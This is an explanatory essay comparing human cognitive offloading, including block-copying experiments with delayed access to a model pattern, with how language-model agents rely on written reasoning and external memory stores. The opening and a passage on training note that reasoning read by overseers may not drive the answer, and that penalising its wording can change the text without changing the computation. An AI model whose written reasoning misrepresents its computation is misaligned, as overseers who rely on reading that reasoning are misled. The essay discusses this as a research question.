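# When People and AI Systems Rely on Their Notes Instead of Internal Memory

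## Notes, internal memory and how reliance is tested

Someone who knows a sister's birthday by heart may also write it on the kitchen calendar as a backup. If the calendar goes missing, they can still send a card on time. The same person may copy a locker combination onto a slip of paper without trying to learn it. The slip is then their only copy, so they can't open the locker if they lose it.

Psychologists call relying on notes a form of cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define the term as using a physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, so that the task is less mentally demanding. This includes tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, but research on memory mostly concerns notes such as shopping lists, calendar entries and phone alerts. An external store is anything outside the person that holds information for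 later use, and internal memory is what the person can remember without it.

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also write things down. Many reason at length in writing before they answer, and models that work on a task for hours may keep notes in files. The written reasoning often looks careful, but the answer may not have depended on it. This matters because developers hope to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, point out that such reading is informative only if the written steps affect the answer.

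### Backup or only copy

The calendar and the slip of paper are examples of different kinds of offloading, which Risko, Kelly, Lu and Pereira distinguished in a 2024 framework. Duplicative offloading means writing something down while also keeping it in internal memory. Substitutive offloading means writing it down and no longer trying to remember it. *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026), a study of reminders that uses this distinction, compares duplicative offloading to backing up a file to the cloud while keeping the local copy, and substitutive offloading to moving the file to the cloud to free disk space.

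Substituting notes for memory frees attention for other things, but the person may not remember the information if the notes become unavailable. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025) compares the effect on memory to directed-forgetting experiments, in which an experimenter tells people that they can forget certain words. People later remember those words less well, and a leading explanation is that they stop trying to memorize them. On that account, people who write something down skip the effort that would have formed a memory, and the writing itself does no damage.

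People probably rarely rely on notes alone. Dupre and Ball note that people often remember the gist of what they have offloaded, and suggest that they may also remember where to find the rest. For example, someone who has written a combination on a slip of paper may not remember the combination but may know which drawer the slip is in.

### Where a language model can hold information

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses the numbers from the layer below to compute a set of numbers for every position. The last layer yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, the software adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

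*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides this process into seven stores, from the raw input to the words on the user's screen. Three of them can hold information that a person would either remember or write down.

A language model holds information in its weights, its activations and the text it processes. The weights are numbers set during training. They store what the model learned then, such as the capital of Peru, and do not change while it answers a question. The activations are temporary results that the model's layers compute as it answers, and the software usually caches some of them to avoid recomputing them for earlier tokens. The text includes the question, any documents supplied with it and every token the model has produced so far. A model can process only a limited length of text at once, called its context window. Written reasoning, also called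 a chain of thought, takes up part of that window, called the scratchpad.

Text in the context window may be lost when a session ends, but files and databases remain. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that save a model's notes this way and fetch the relevant ones later. A file affects the model only after some of its content is loaded back into the context window.

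A model's internal memory consists of its weights and activations, while its external stores are the text in its context and its files. The boundary between internal and external is less clear than it is for a person, because a model can use text only by computing activations from it. An experimenter who deletes a passage must therefore also discard the activations computed from it, or information from the passage will remain in the model.

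### More than a shopping list

Zhou and colleagues borrow an observation from the psychologist Donald Norman that a shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling items with the easier one of recognising them on paper, without enlarging the shopper's memory. The list helps with little else, so the shopper still has to work out how much flour a cake for twelve people needs.

Written reasoning stores results too. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes components of language models, called iteration heads, that use the last written step to produce the next one. Writing also gives the model more computation. While the model produces a single token, information moves only upwards from layer to layer, so a model with forty layers can perform roughly forty steps in a row if each step needs the result of the one before. A result from the top layer can return to the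 bottom only as a written token, after which the model can use all its layers again to continue from that result.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then describes a hundred swaps. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time. A model that must answer at once has to process all hundred in a single pass through its fixed number of layers. This is possible for some long problems, such as adding up a hundred numbers, because much of the work can happen in parallel, but other problems have no such shortcut. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limit on what a model can compute without notes to this fixed depth.

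People get something similar from doing long division on paper, so models' notes differ from human notes in degree. Still, a shopper who loses a list loses facts that were once in mind, while a model that loses its written reasoning can lose results it never had anywhere else. The loss may also make no difference, because, as Boman stresses, later computation may ignore the text.

### Taking notes away and planting errors

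Experimenters have to intervene to find out how much an agent relies on its notes, because watching it write them is not enough. They intervene in two main ways.

A withdrawal test removes the notes and measures how far performance falls:

withdrawal drop = score with notes − score without notes

He and colleagues call this quantity the load-bearing gap. An experimenter can replace the reasoning with filler of the same length, instead of deleting it, to make sure the model doesn't do worse merely because it has less text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested partial deletions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer each time. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half of the reasoning probably did not affect it.

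With people, the drop in recall when a list is withheld does not by itself show whether the list was a backup to memorising (duplicative offloading) or a replacement for it (substitutive offloading). Their recall must also be compared with that of people who never expected any help. Suppose a person who knows from the start that there will be no list recalls six words out of twenty, and a person with a list gets all twenty. If someone who was promised a list and then denied it also recalls six, that person was memorising as hard as the one who expected no list, but if they recall only two, the list had replaced memorising. Even this comparison is not conclusive, since Dupre and Ball caution that people may also do badly because they had planned to retrieve the information through the reminder, or because its absence upset their expectations. For a language model, the closest equivalent to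 deciding not to study occurs in training, where a model that always had a scratchpad may never have learned to manage without one.

In a corruption test, the experimenter puts an error in the agent's notes and counts how often the agent follows it. Jia and Mu alter one step of a model's reasoning, delete everything after that step and make the model continue from there. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports the same kind of test on people. Volunteers typed a spoken list of words into a computer file, and the experimenters secretly added a word before giving the file back. In the first experiment, all 72 participants copied out the extra word, but those who found it at the top of their list were, on average, only 46% confident that they had heard it. A corruption test measures what an agent does with a note, which may differ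 from how much the agent believes it.

It would be natural to assume that the two tests agree. They need not, as three imaginary agents show.

*Invented scores, out of 100 questions*

| Agent | Correct with sound notes | Correct without notes | Correct with an error in the notes | Answers that follow the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 30 | 92 | 4 |
| B | 95 | 93 | 38 | 58 |
| C | 95 | 94 | 94 | 1 |

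Agent A can't do the task without notes, but it notices when a note disagrees with its source and corrects it, so a mistake in the notes does little harm. Agent B could do the task without notes but follows them even when they are wrong, like a driver who knows the way home but still turns where the satnav says. Agent C writes notes but doesn't use them.

Researchers call notes or reasoning "load-bearing" when a result depends on them, but the table shows that the word has two meanings. A's notes are load-bearing in the withdrawal sense because A needs them, while B's are load-bearing in the corruption sense because they influence B's answers. He and colleagues use the withdrawal sense. Jia and Mu use the corruption sense and say that whether a model needs its reasoning is a separate question. A finding about one kind of dependence does not apply to the other.

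At least one real model behaves like Agent A. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave school arithmetic problems to Qwen 2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model got 96% right when given worked reasoning and 30% when given only the question. It still got 94% right when the reasoning was sound but ended in a wrong answer. This planted error was easy to catch because the correct steps were directly above it, and an error earlier in the reasoning might have lowered accuracy more. Garcia also argues that a corruption test needs a no-notes control before anyone interprets it. The table shows why, since A and C look almost identical in the last two columns even though A needs its notes and C never uses them.

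### What might push an agent towards its notes

The most obvious candidate is access cost, meaning the time, effort or money it takes to write to a store or read from it. Gilbert (2024), in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making*, models people as weighing the value of remembering something against what each way of remembering it requires. Keeping an item in the head takes up room that something else could have used. Making a reminder takes a small physical effort, but the space for reminders is practically unlimited. If people do choose this way, raising the access cost should make them consult the store less and hold more in their heads, so withdrawing the store should hurt them less. *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, a study in which people copy patterns, starts from the same expectation.

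It is less clear that a machine should behave this way. A person feels a delay, but a language model's weights stay fixed during a task, so a slow or expensive file can change its behaviour only if the text it reads reveals the delay or expense, or if earlier training penalised delay.

People also act on what they believe about their memory, and those beliefs may be wrong. In *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2023) conclude that metacognition, a person's judgement of their own mental abilities, guides the choice between memory and reminders, and that individuals have biases in this choice that are stable over time. Two people with equally good memories should therefore differ in how much they write down if one of them trusts their memory less. If ability alone decided how much people write down, an experimenter who compared people with equally good memories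 would find no such difference.

The store's reliability should also matter. Dupre and Ball expect people to stop rehearsing what a dependable reminder will supply, and to keep rehearsing when the reminder may fail. If reminders have always worked and are then unexpectedly removed, people should therefore do worse than those who never had reminders. They should also be slower to catch an error in a store they trust, so in this case both tests should show greater reliance. A model has no such experience of a store's reliability unless its context records past failures or its training included them.

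Training can change how much a model relies on its written reasoning, and it has no close human equivalent in these experiments. Reinforcement learning makes actions followed by reward more likely. A model that earns reward more often after writing out its steps should come to write more of them, and its performance should drop more when they are withdrawn. But practice at long reasoning may also teach a model to check itself, making it less likely to follow errors in the text. Jia and Mu found that a model with such training followed planted errors less often overall than two ordinary chat models did, though they could not fully separate the effect of training from differences in ability. The same training could therefore make a model more reliant on written reasoning in a withdrawal test and less reliant in a corruption test. Developers can also reward or penalise the wording of the reasoning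 directly, which may change the text without changing the computation behind the answer.

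## Copying a pattern when each look costs time

Much of the evidence on how people respond when looking something up takes more time or effort comes from a task in which they use loose blocks to copy a pattern of coloured blocks, called the model. The model is an external store that is already filled, so participants only have to read it and never have to write a note or set a reminder. An experimenter can make each look slower and see whether people look less and remember more.

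### Two looks for one block

*Memory Representations in Natural Tasks* (Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz, 1995) uses block copying to study short-term memory in people who are free to choose how much to remember. *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* (Pelz, 1995) describes a version with real blocks. Ten people sat in front of an almost upright board that held a model of eight blocks in four colours, a supply of loose blocks and an empty workspace. They had to copy the model with one hand, as fast as they could without mistakes, while a headband camera recorded where they looked.

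To copy a block, a person must know its colour before picking up a matching one and its position before putting it down. Participants tended to collect these two facts separately:

1. Look at the model to find the colour of the next block.
2. Pick up a loose block of that colour.
3. Look at the model again to find the block's position.
4. Put the block down in the workspace.

Pelz found that people can copy several blocks from memory, yet participants looked at the model pattern an average of 1.43 times per block. When every block had the same colour, so that only position mattered, four participants reduced their looks from 1.6 to 1.0 per block, which indicates that the extra looks were not just filling time while the hand caught up.

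Looking twice also seemed to waste time. *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims and colleagues, 2006) reports that Ballard and colleagues timed the two-look method at about 3 seconds per block, and a method with one look and more memorizing at about 1.5 seconds. People apparently took the extra 1.5 seconds to avoid remembering where one block went.

### Sparing memory or saving time

One explanation, which Gray and colleagues call the minimum memory hypothesis, is that people accept extra time and movement so that they have less to hold in mind. They would have good reason to, because a person can hold only a few things in mind at once and may soon need to remember something more important. Looking again whenever they need to know something is also an easy rule to follow, because people don't have to compare times that differ by a fraction of a second.

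The hypothesis allows for people to look less often when each look takes longer. Pelz moved the model further away, so that participants had to turn their heads and bodies to see it, which added about 420 milliseconds to each look. Nine participants went from an average of 1.43 looks per block to 1.17. Even the one who looked least averaged 6.4 looks for eight blocks. One would expect this if people dislike using their memory and rely on it only a little more when looking takes longer.

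Gray and colleagues defend a rival account, the soft constraints hypothesis. It holds that people choose whichever sequence of small actions takes the least time, and that a second spent remembering counts the same as a second spent looking or moving. On this account, using memory takes time to memorize an item, time to recall it, and, if the person has forgotten it, time to look again. Limited memory needs no special protection, because anyone who tries to remember too much will forget some of it and lose time.

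Hard constraints determine what is possible in a task. For example, nobody can read a covered model without opening it. Time is a soft constraint because it only makes some of the possible choices more likely, and training or a deliberate decision can override it. The hypothesis also applies only to actions that last between about a third of a second and three seconds, so a person may save time at every step and still finish late.

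The 1995 timings seem to be a serious problem for this account, since people chose a method that took twice as long. Gray and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair. Participants used the quick method only towards the end of a pattern, after many looks at the model, and by then they may have learned where the last blocks went. The 1.5 seconds recorded for the quick method would leave out the time spent on that earlier learning. The reply removes the evidence that looking twice was slower, but it doesn't show that looking twice was faster, because nobody knows how long the earlier learning took.

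### Adding a delay

Gray and colleagues used a computer version of the task called Blocks World. Grey boxes covered the model, the supply and the workspace, which Ballard and colleagues had left in view, and participants could open only one box at a time. The supply and the workspace opened as soon as the mouse entered them. Clicking on a block turned the cursor into a small block of the same colour, so nobody had to remember the colour while carrying it. Each model had eight blocks at random places in an invisible four-by-four grid, and participants had to copy it correctly before moving on.

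The researchers ran three experiments, varying how long it took to look at the pattern. Each condition had 16 to 18 students, and each student took part in only one condition. Each student copied 40 or 48 patterns, and the researchers discarded the first ten as practice.

In the first experiment, students looked at the model 6.8 times per pattern when they opened it by holding down a key, 6.4 times when they moved the mouse onto it, and 4.1 times when they also had to wait one second. In the second experiment, they opened the model without a wait by clicking a large, small or tiny button. Looks fell from 5.1 per pattern with the large button to 3.5 with the tiny one. A tiny button takes both more care and more time to hit, so this result didn't show whether effort or time caused the drop. The third experiment therefore varied only the wait.

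*Results of the third experiment*

| Delay before the model appeared (seconds) | Looks per pattern | Length of first look (seconds) | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.39 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.49 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.94 |
| 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.11 |
| 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 3.58 |

With the longest delay, students looked about half as often as with no delay, but their first look lasted almost three times as long and they placed more blocks after it. The task was the same once the model was open, so they probably spent the extra viewing time memorizing. The last two columns also avoid the flaw in the 1995 comparison, because students couldn't have learned a pattern before first seeing it.

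Fu and Gray (2000), in *Memory versus Perceptual-Motor Tradeoffs in a Blocks World Task*, examine in more detail what appear to be the data from the first experiment. Students placed 33% of blocks without looking at the model again when they opened it with a key, and 58% when they had to wait a second. They rarely looked once for colour and again for position, the method Ballard's participants had preferred, and did so for 5% of placements in the key condition. Fu and Gray suggest that this was because opening a grey box takes longer than moving one's eyes. The experiments with grey boxes therefore did not test the very quick looks that had inspired the minimum memory hypothesis.

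Gray and colleagues concede that a shift towards memory does not settle the dispute. Someone reluctant to use memory will also use more of it when looking becomes slow enough. Telling the two accounts apart requires knowing how much a person would memorize if only time mattered.

### A simulation that minimizes time

The researchers built the Ideal Performer Model, a computer simulation of a person doing the task. Before each look, the simulated person decides how many blocks to memorize, from one up to the number still missing. They memorize those blocks, place the ones they can recall, and look again if any are still missing.

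Each action takes as long as earlier research suggests it takes a person. Shifting attention takes 185 milliseconds, for example, and clicking the mouse takes 150. The simulation also forgets as people do, according to an established theory of memory in which every item has a strength, called its activation:

activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …) + random noise

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the seconds since each time the simulation used the item. Suppose it used an item three times, all about four seconds ago. Without noise, the activation is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Five seconds later it falls to ln(1), or 0. Recall fails when activation is below 0.325, so the simulation would usually remember the item after four seconds and forget it after nine. An item with lower activation also takes longer to recall. Memorizing many blocks at once is therefore risky, because the simulation may forget the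 last ones while it places the others.

The simulation learns how many blocks to memorize by reinforcement learning, with time as the penalty. For every number of missing blocks and every plan, it keeps an estimate of how long the rest of the pattern will take, and it corrects the estimate after each attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (time just spent + best estimate for the blocks still missing − old estimate)

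The number α sets the size of the correction and shrinks with experience. Suppose the simulation estimates that it will need 28 seconds if it starts by memorizing three blocks. It tries this, spends 11 seconds, places only two blocks and estimates another 19 seconds for the other six. That makes 30 seconds in total, so the original estimate moves up from 28 towards 30. Gray and colleagues trained the simulation on 100,000 patterns for each delay. They used this method because, with enough practice, it finds the fastest plan. They do not suggest that people learn this way.

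The estimates show when memorizing starts to save time. The table gives the expected time to copy a whole pattern, depending on how many blocks the simulation tries to memorize at its first look. The simulation chooses the fastest plan at every later look.

*Expected time to copy the whole pattern, in seconds*

| Delay (seconds) | Memorize one block first | Memorize four first | Memorize all eight first |
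|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.50 | 26.77 | 27.88 |
| 0.2 | 27.62 | 27.64 | 28.60 |
| 0.4 | 28.48 | 28.37 | 29.24 |
| 0.8 | 30.41 | 29.94 | 30.56 |
| 1.6 | 33.63 | 32.73 | 32.93 |
| 3.2 | 39.75 | 38.04 | 37.61 |

Compare starting with one block and starting with all eight. At a delay of 0.8 seconds, starting with one block is 0.15 seconds faster. At 1.6 seconds, starting with all eight is 0.70 seconds faster. The balance has shifted by 0.85 seconds while the delay grew by 0.8, so if it shifts steadily, the two plans break even at

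0.8 + 0.8 × (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.94 seconds

The reason is that the one-block plan takes more looks. When the delay grows from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, that plan becomes 3.22 seconds slower, as expected from about four looks with 0.8 seconds of extra waiting each. The eight-block plan becomes 2.37 seconds slower, which corresponds to about three looks. Trying to memorize everything therefore saves roughly one look, and at a delay of about 0.94 seconds, that look takes as long as the extra memorizing. Starting with four blocks becomes faster than starting with one at a much shorter delay, about 0.23 seconds.

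For any given delay, the best and worst first plans differ by only 0.6 to 2.1 seconds in a pattern that takes about half a minute to copy. Gray and colleagues did not expect people to find the best plan every time, so they made the simulation choose with some randomness. If one plan is a second faster than another, the simulation chooses the faster one 88.5% of the time.

The simulation came close to the students' behaviour. The researchers adjusted four numbers, three for memory and one for randomness, to match the average number of blocks that students placed after the first look. They kept those numbers fixed when predicting the students' other results. Across the different delays, the predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the number of looks and 98% of the variation in the length of the first look. High percentages are fairly easy to reach with only six averages that all rise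 or fall steadily. The typical errors, about 0.4 looks per pattern and 0.4 seconds per first look, are more informative.

The fit shows that people could behave this way without any special reluctance to use memory. It does not rule out a small reluctance, because Gray and colleagues had no rival simulation to compare. They found no version of the minimum memory hypothesis precise enough to program. However, they tried several speeds of recall in their simulation, and the fastest matched the students best, which favours their account. If students had avoided using memory more than the time it took would justify, a slower speed would probably have matched better.

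The virtual reality study *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory* suggests why people may seem to avoid relying on memory even if they care only about time. Participants looked at the model for longer when they had to move further to see it, and also when they memorized more details before looking away. Looking time rose especially steeply between three details and four. If each further detail takes longer to memorize than the one before, a person in a hurry will memorize far fewer details than they could.

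### Quick memory that is often wrong

The two hypotheses differ most clearly when looking is reliable and memory is not. In *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, Gray and Fu (2004) asked people to program a simulated video recorder with the channel, day and times of television shows. These details were just below the recorder on the same screen. One group could always see them. Another had to move the mouse and click on a grey box to see each detail. A third also had grey boxes but had to memorize the details and pass a test before programming each show.

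The group that had memorized the details made the fewest errors and needed the fewest attempts. The group with visible details came next, and the group with grey boxes that had not memorized the details did worst. People in these last two groups could have spared their memory and made few mistakes by looking up every detail with a glance or a click, but they often relied on what they half remembered from an earlier look.

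Gray and Fu explain this as a race between looking and remembering. They estimated that opening a grey box took 1 to 1.5 seconds, while recalling a poorly learned detail took 0.5 to 1 second. Remembering was usually faster, and people acted on what they remembered even when it was wrong. They then lost far more time to the mistakes than they had saved. The explanation works less well for the people who could always see the details. A glance took them about half a second, so looking should have been at least as fast as remembering.

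### Planning, interruptions and habits

Copying requires little thought, so Waldron, Patrick and Duggan (2011), in *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving*, turned the task into a sliding puzzle. Thirty-six students moved blocks one at a time into empty spaces until they matched a target pattern. Students made 1.12 moves per look when the target was always visible, 3.31 when it appeared as the mouse moved onto it, and 9.52 when it appeared 2.5 seconds after that. The first figure is not quite comparable with the others because it counts glances. The others count openings of the target, and students often glanced back and forth several times during one opening.

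The delay changed when students planned as well as how much they remembered. Their own puzzle was always visible, so they could compare it with the target while the target was open, plan a series of moves and then make them quickly from memory. In a second experiment, students thought aloud as they worked. Those with a delay mostly stated their plans before they started moving blocks, while those without one mostly planned as they went. Neither group needed significantly more moves to solve the puzzle.

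If slow access makes people memorize more, they should also cope better when they lose the store. Morgan, Patrick and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Improving Memory after Interruption* by having participants copy patterns of ten blocks. After the last one, they covered the pattern without warning and asked participants to rebuild it from memory, which is close to a withdrawal test. Among participants who hadn't been interrupted, those who could always see the pattern recalled 0.6 blocks on average. Those who had to move the mouse to see it recalled 2.3, and those who also had to wait 2.5 seconds recalled 4.5.

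Other participants in the same experiment had to stop copying at times to do sums for ten seconds. When 15 of the 30 patterns included an interruption, people with the 2.5-second delay resumed copying without looking at the pattern again 53% of the time, compared with 2% for people who only had to move the mouse. With 25 interrupted patterns, the gap narrowed to 26% versus 8%. Morgan and colleagues had predicted this change because frequent interruptions make memorizing less worthwhile.

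People who relied more on memory made more mistakes and took longer. In an earlier experiment with no interruptions, people who had to wait one second for each look at the model misplaced about one block per pattern, twice as many as people who could always see it. They also took 45.7 seconds per pattern, while people who only had to move the mouse to see the model took 35.6. Waiting alone probably does not explain the ten-second difference. The mouse-only group placed about two blocks after the first look, so they probably needed fewer than ten looks to place ten blocks. If the delay group had looked just as often, their one-second waits would have added less than ten seconds.

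This is a rough comparison between different people, but it suggests that those with the delay memorized more than was good for their speed. The minimum memory hypothesis predicts the opposite mistake, memorizing too little. The result also fits poorly with the Ideal Performer Model, which minimizes the time for the whole pattern. The soft constraints hypothesis can accommodate the result because it predicts only that people save time on steps of up to three seconds. This also makes it harder to refute, since it is compatible with people being either fast or slow overall.

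It is well established that people look less often and memorize more when they have to wait longer for each look. *Differential aspects of attention predict the depth of visual working memory encoding* describes experiments with waits of 0.2, 1.5 and 3 seconds, which generally showed this effect. One of them used shapes that are hard to put into words, so people do not seem to need names such as "red" and "blue" to shift towards memory. Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024), in *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability*, point out that earlier studies kept the delay stable and predictable. Participants could therefore learn how long they would have to wait, which is often impossible with a slow website or a busy colleague.

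People who have adapted to a delay do not immediately return to their earlier behaviour when the delay ends. In *The influence of training and experience on memory strategy* (Patrick, Morgan and colleagues, 2015), one group copied 30 patterns with a 2.5-second delay on each look, while another practised without the delay. According to *The transcendental mind*, the Psychonomic Society's summary of the study, the first group placed an average of 3.45 blocks after their first look, compared with 2.15 for the second. Over the next ten patterns, when neither group had a delay, the averages were 2.86 and 2.14, so just over half of the difference remained.

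In another experiment, Patrick and colleagues found that this habit forms quickly. When they introduced the delay partway through a pattern, two slow looks in a row were enough to make people memorize more. How much someone relies on a store may therefore reflect how slow it used to be as well as how slow it is now.

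## Software agents whose memory store is fast or slow

Language models that work on long tasks also use memory stores, and some stores return results thousands of times faster than others. Such a model usually runs inside an agent, a program that calls the model in a loop. The model reads its context and requests an action, then the program carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next call. Each call to the model is a step. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's reply and may contain many steps.

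### Saving and fetching

The model has no direct access to its store. To save a fact, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding program copies the fact to a file or database. To get the fact back, the model writes a query, and the program pastes the best matches into the context. Many stores search by meaning. A small network called an embedding model turns every note and query into a list of numbers, and the store returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. Each lookup in such a store takes two operations, embedding the query and searching the store.

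Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an agent with two memory tools. *Don't Lose the Thread* describes the design as a machine version of cognitive offloading. One tool adds, changes or deletes notes about the plan and about facts the agent has confirmed. The other clears the conversation and restarts the model with only its instructions, the question and the notes. In the paper's example, the agent finds that X is 42, saves this in a note, clears the conversation, finds that Y is 58 and answers with their sum, 100. Clearing the conversation removes the search result that gave 42, so the note becomes the agent's only copy of that value.

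### How many lookups fit

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, work out how often an agent can consult its store if memory may take up only a certain share of its time. Suppose that each step takes r seconds of reasoning and includes f lookups of c seconds each. The step then lasts r + f × c seconds. If lookups may take at most a share b of that time, the limit is

f × c = b × (r + f × c)

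Moving the lookups to one side gives f × c × (1 − b) = b × r, so

f = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (r ÷ c)

If an agent reasons for one second per step and memory lookups can take up 10% of the total step time, it has 0.111 seconds per step for lookups. How many lookups fit in that time depends on where the memory store and the embedding model run.

*Affordable lookups per step, with b = 0.1 and r = 1 second*

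| Embedding model | Store | Time per lookup (milliseconds) | Lookups per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine | Same machine | 0.1166 | 953 |
| Over a network | Same machine | 202 | 0.55 |
| Over a network | Over a network | 312 | 0.36 |

An agent that embeds its queries and searches its memory store over the network has time for about one lookup every three steps. Moving only the store to the agent's own machine doesn't help much, because embedding the query accounts for most of the delay.

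Khan and Lipizzi apply the same formula to people. They assume that a deliberate mental act takes about a second and that looking something up in working memory takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. This gives roughly 0.6 to 2 lookups per act, and they argue that a result so close to one fits the known limits of human working memory. But the result is close to one only because they set b, the share of time that memory can take, at 10%. If memory could take half a person's time, the same formula would allow 5 to 20 lookups. They offer no measurement showing that people keep to 10%, or to any fixed share.

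The block-copying results suggest that people don't limit waiting to a fixed share of their time. If they did, total waiting time should stay roughly steady as each look becomes slower. When Gray and colleagues raised the delay from 0.2 to 3.2 seconds, students looked less often, but their total waiting time per pattern still rose from about 1 second to about 9.

### A guard with a time limit

Khan and Lipizzi tested whether a slow memory store harms an agent's work. They had two models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, review 24 security alerts, six per turn, and decide whether to investigate each one or skip it as a repeat. Half of the alerts were reworded repeats of earlier ones. The models could see only the last four exchanges, so much of their earlier work was out of view.

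Before each investigation, a piece of ordinary code called a loop guard searched the store for an earlier investigation of the same problem on the same computer. If it found one, it cancelled the new investigation. The guard had 100 milliseconds per turn for lookups. When too little of that time remained for another lookup, investigations went ahead without this check. The researchers varied only the delay they added to each lookup.

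*Average results over five sets of alerts*

| Added delay (milliseconds) | Lookups the guard could afford | Repeated investigations, GPT-5-nano (of 12) | Repeated investigations, GPT-5-mini (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The models recognised about five of the twelve repeats on their own. With a fast store, the guard made about 19 lookups, for the twelve new alerts and the seven or so repeats that the models had missed. At 110 milliseconds, a single lookup took longer than the whole allowance, so the guard never ran and all the missed repeats went through.

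The store gave correct answers at every speed, and the models received the same instructions. The guard, not the models, decided how often to consult the store, and the researchers had set the guard's time limit. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a system rations lookups, but not that a model would choose to ration them.

The program can avoid most repeated investigations by loading the store's contents once at the start of each turn. With this design and no guard, the models averaged only 0.6 and 0.4 repeated investigations. This method can miss repeats that arise within a turn, but it needs only one lookup per turn. People who faced a delay did something similar by taking fewer, longer looks, although they adapted without being told to, while an engineer has to choose the method for a software agent.

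### Whether a model has a reason to save time

A language model does not run while it waits for a lookup, so it can detect a delay only from the text that comes back. Adding the time to that text may not be enough to make the model take the delay into account. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested agents on more than 1,800 conversations in which the right moment to use a tool depended on how much time had passed. By default, the agents ignored the time between messages. Even when they could read the times, their decisions matched people's preferences poorly. The study covered pauses in conversation rather than slow memory stores, but an agent that handles pauses badly is unlikely to limit its use of a slow store unless prompted.

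Training could encourage a model to save time by lowering its reward for every second or lookup it uses. Zhu and colleagues instead rewarded their agent only for following the required format and answering correctly. With instructions alone, their small model, Qwen3-8B, used its note-taking tool 20.6 times per task. Training it to imitate examples from a stronger model cut this to 3.9, and reinforcement learning, which did not penalize time, then left it almost unchanged at 4.1.

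Models may still learn to look things up sparingly for other reasons. Every fetched note takes up space in the context, and Zhu and colleagues stopped each training run after 50 turns, so a wasted request could prevent the agent from answering. Neither limit depends on how many seconds a lookup takes. The closest machine equivalent of the block-copying experiments would let the model decide when to look, and would compare slow and fast stores with and without a penalty for time during training. Khan and Lipizzi did not test this.

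### Saving often and reading once

Khan and Lipizzi also gave agents direct control over a store. A user planning a trip mentioned five lasting facts, such as being vegetarian, and asked for all of them at the end of a six-turn conversation. The agents could see only the last four messages. Four models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5, recalled none of the facts without a store, even when the instructions warned them that earlier messages would disappear. With tools for saving and recalling notes, they recalled an average of between 3.6 and 4.8 facts.

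By the withdrawal test, these agents depended entirely on the store. But they saved 7 to 17 items and read the store just once per run. That reading returned at most eight notes, several of which were near-copies of the same fact. Every fact missing from an answer was also missing from those notes. When the program silently discarded near-copies instead of saving them, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

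The models read their notes only once, but this doesn't show that they neglected them, because their instructions told them to recall notes when the user asked for earlier information, and the user asked only once. A later repeat of the experiment provides better evidence of neglect. GPT-5-nano had the same instructions, but in some runs it saved facts and never called the recall tool. The number of notes is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent relies on them. One agent had 17 notes and used eight at most, and GPT-5-nano didn't rely on its notes at all in the runs where it never read them.

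The agents could also manage without a store by repeating every fact at the end of every reply, which kept the facts within the last four messages. This worked in all twenty runs. In a 25-turn version of the task, repetition cost 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as running the agent with no memory aid, compared with 1.00 to 1.26 times for the store without near-copies. At six turns the two methods cost about the same, so which one is cheaper depends on how long the conversation lasts.

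### Searching with and without an index

A store on a fast machine can still be slow to use if the agent has to search through all of it. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) measures how much work access takes by the number of pages read, where a page is a block of text small enough to fit in the model's context window.

Suppose a store has N pages in random order and one of them holds the answer. The answer is equally likely to be on the first page the agent opens, the second, and so on up to the last, so the average number of pages read is

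(1 + 2 + … + N) ÷ N = (N + 1) ÷ 2

An index can direct the agent to the right part of a store of N pages. If each index page divides the remaining pages into b parts, the agent has N ÷ b pages left to search after reading one index page, N ÷ b² after two, and so on. It needs to read at most log_b N index pages, rounded up, plus the page with the answer. For a million pages and b = 100, that is 4 pages, compared with about 500,000 without an index.

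An index saves more page reads as an agent adds to its own store. If the agent starts with an empty store, then adds one page and searches once per step, a thousand steps take about 250,000 page reads without an index and at most about 2,900 with one, not counting the work of maintaining the index.

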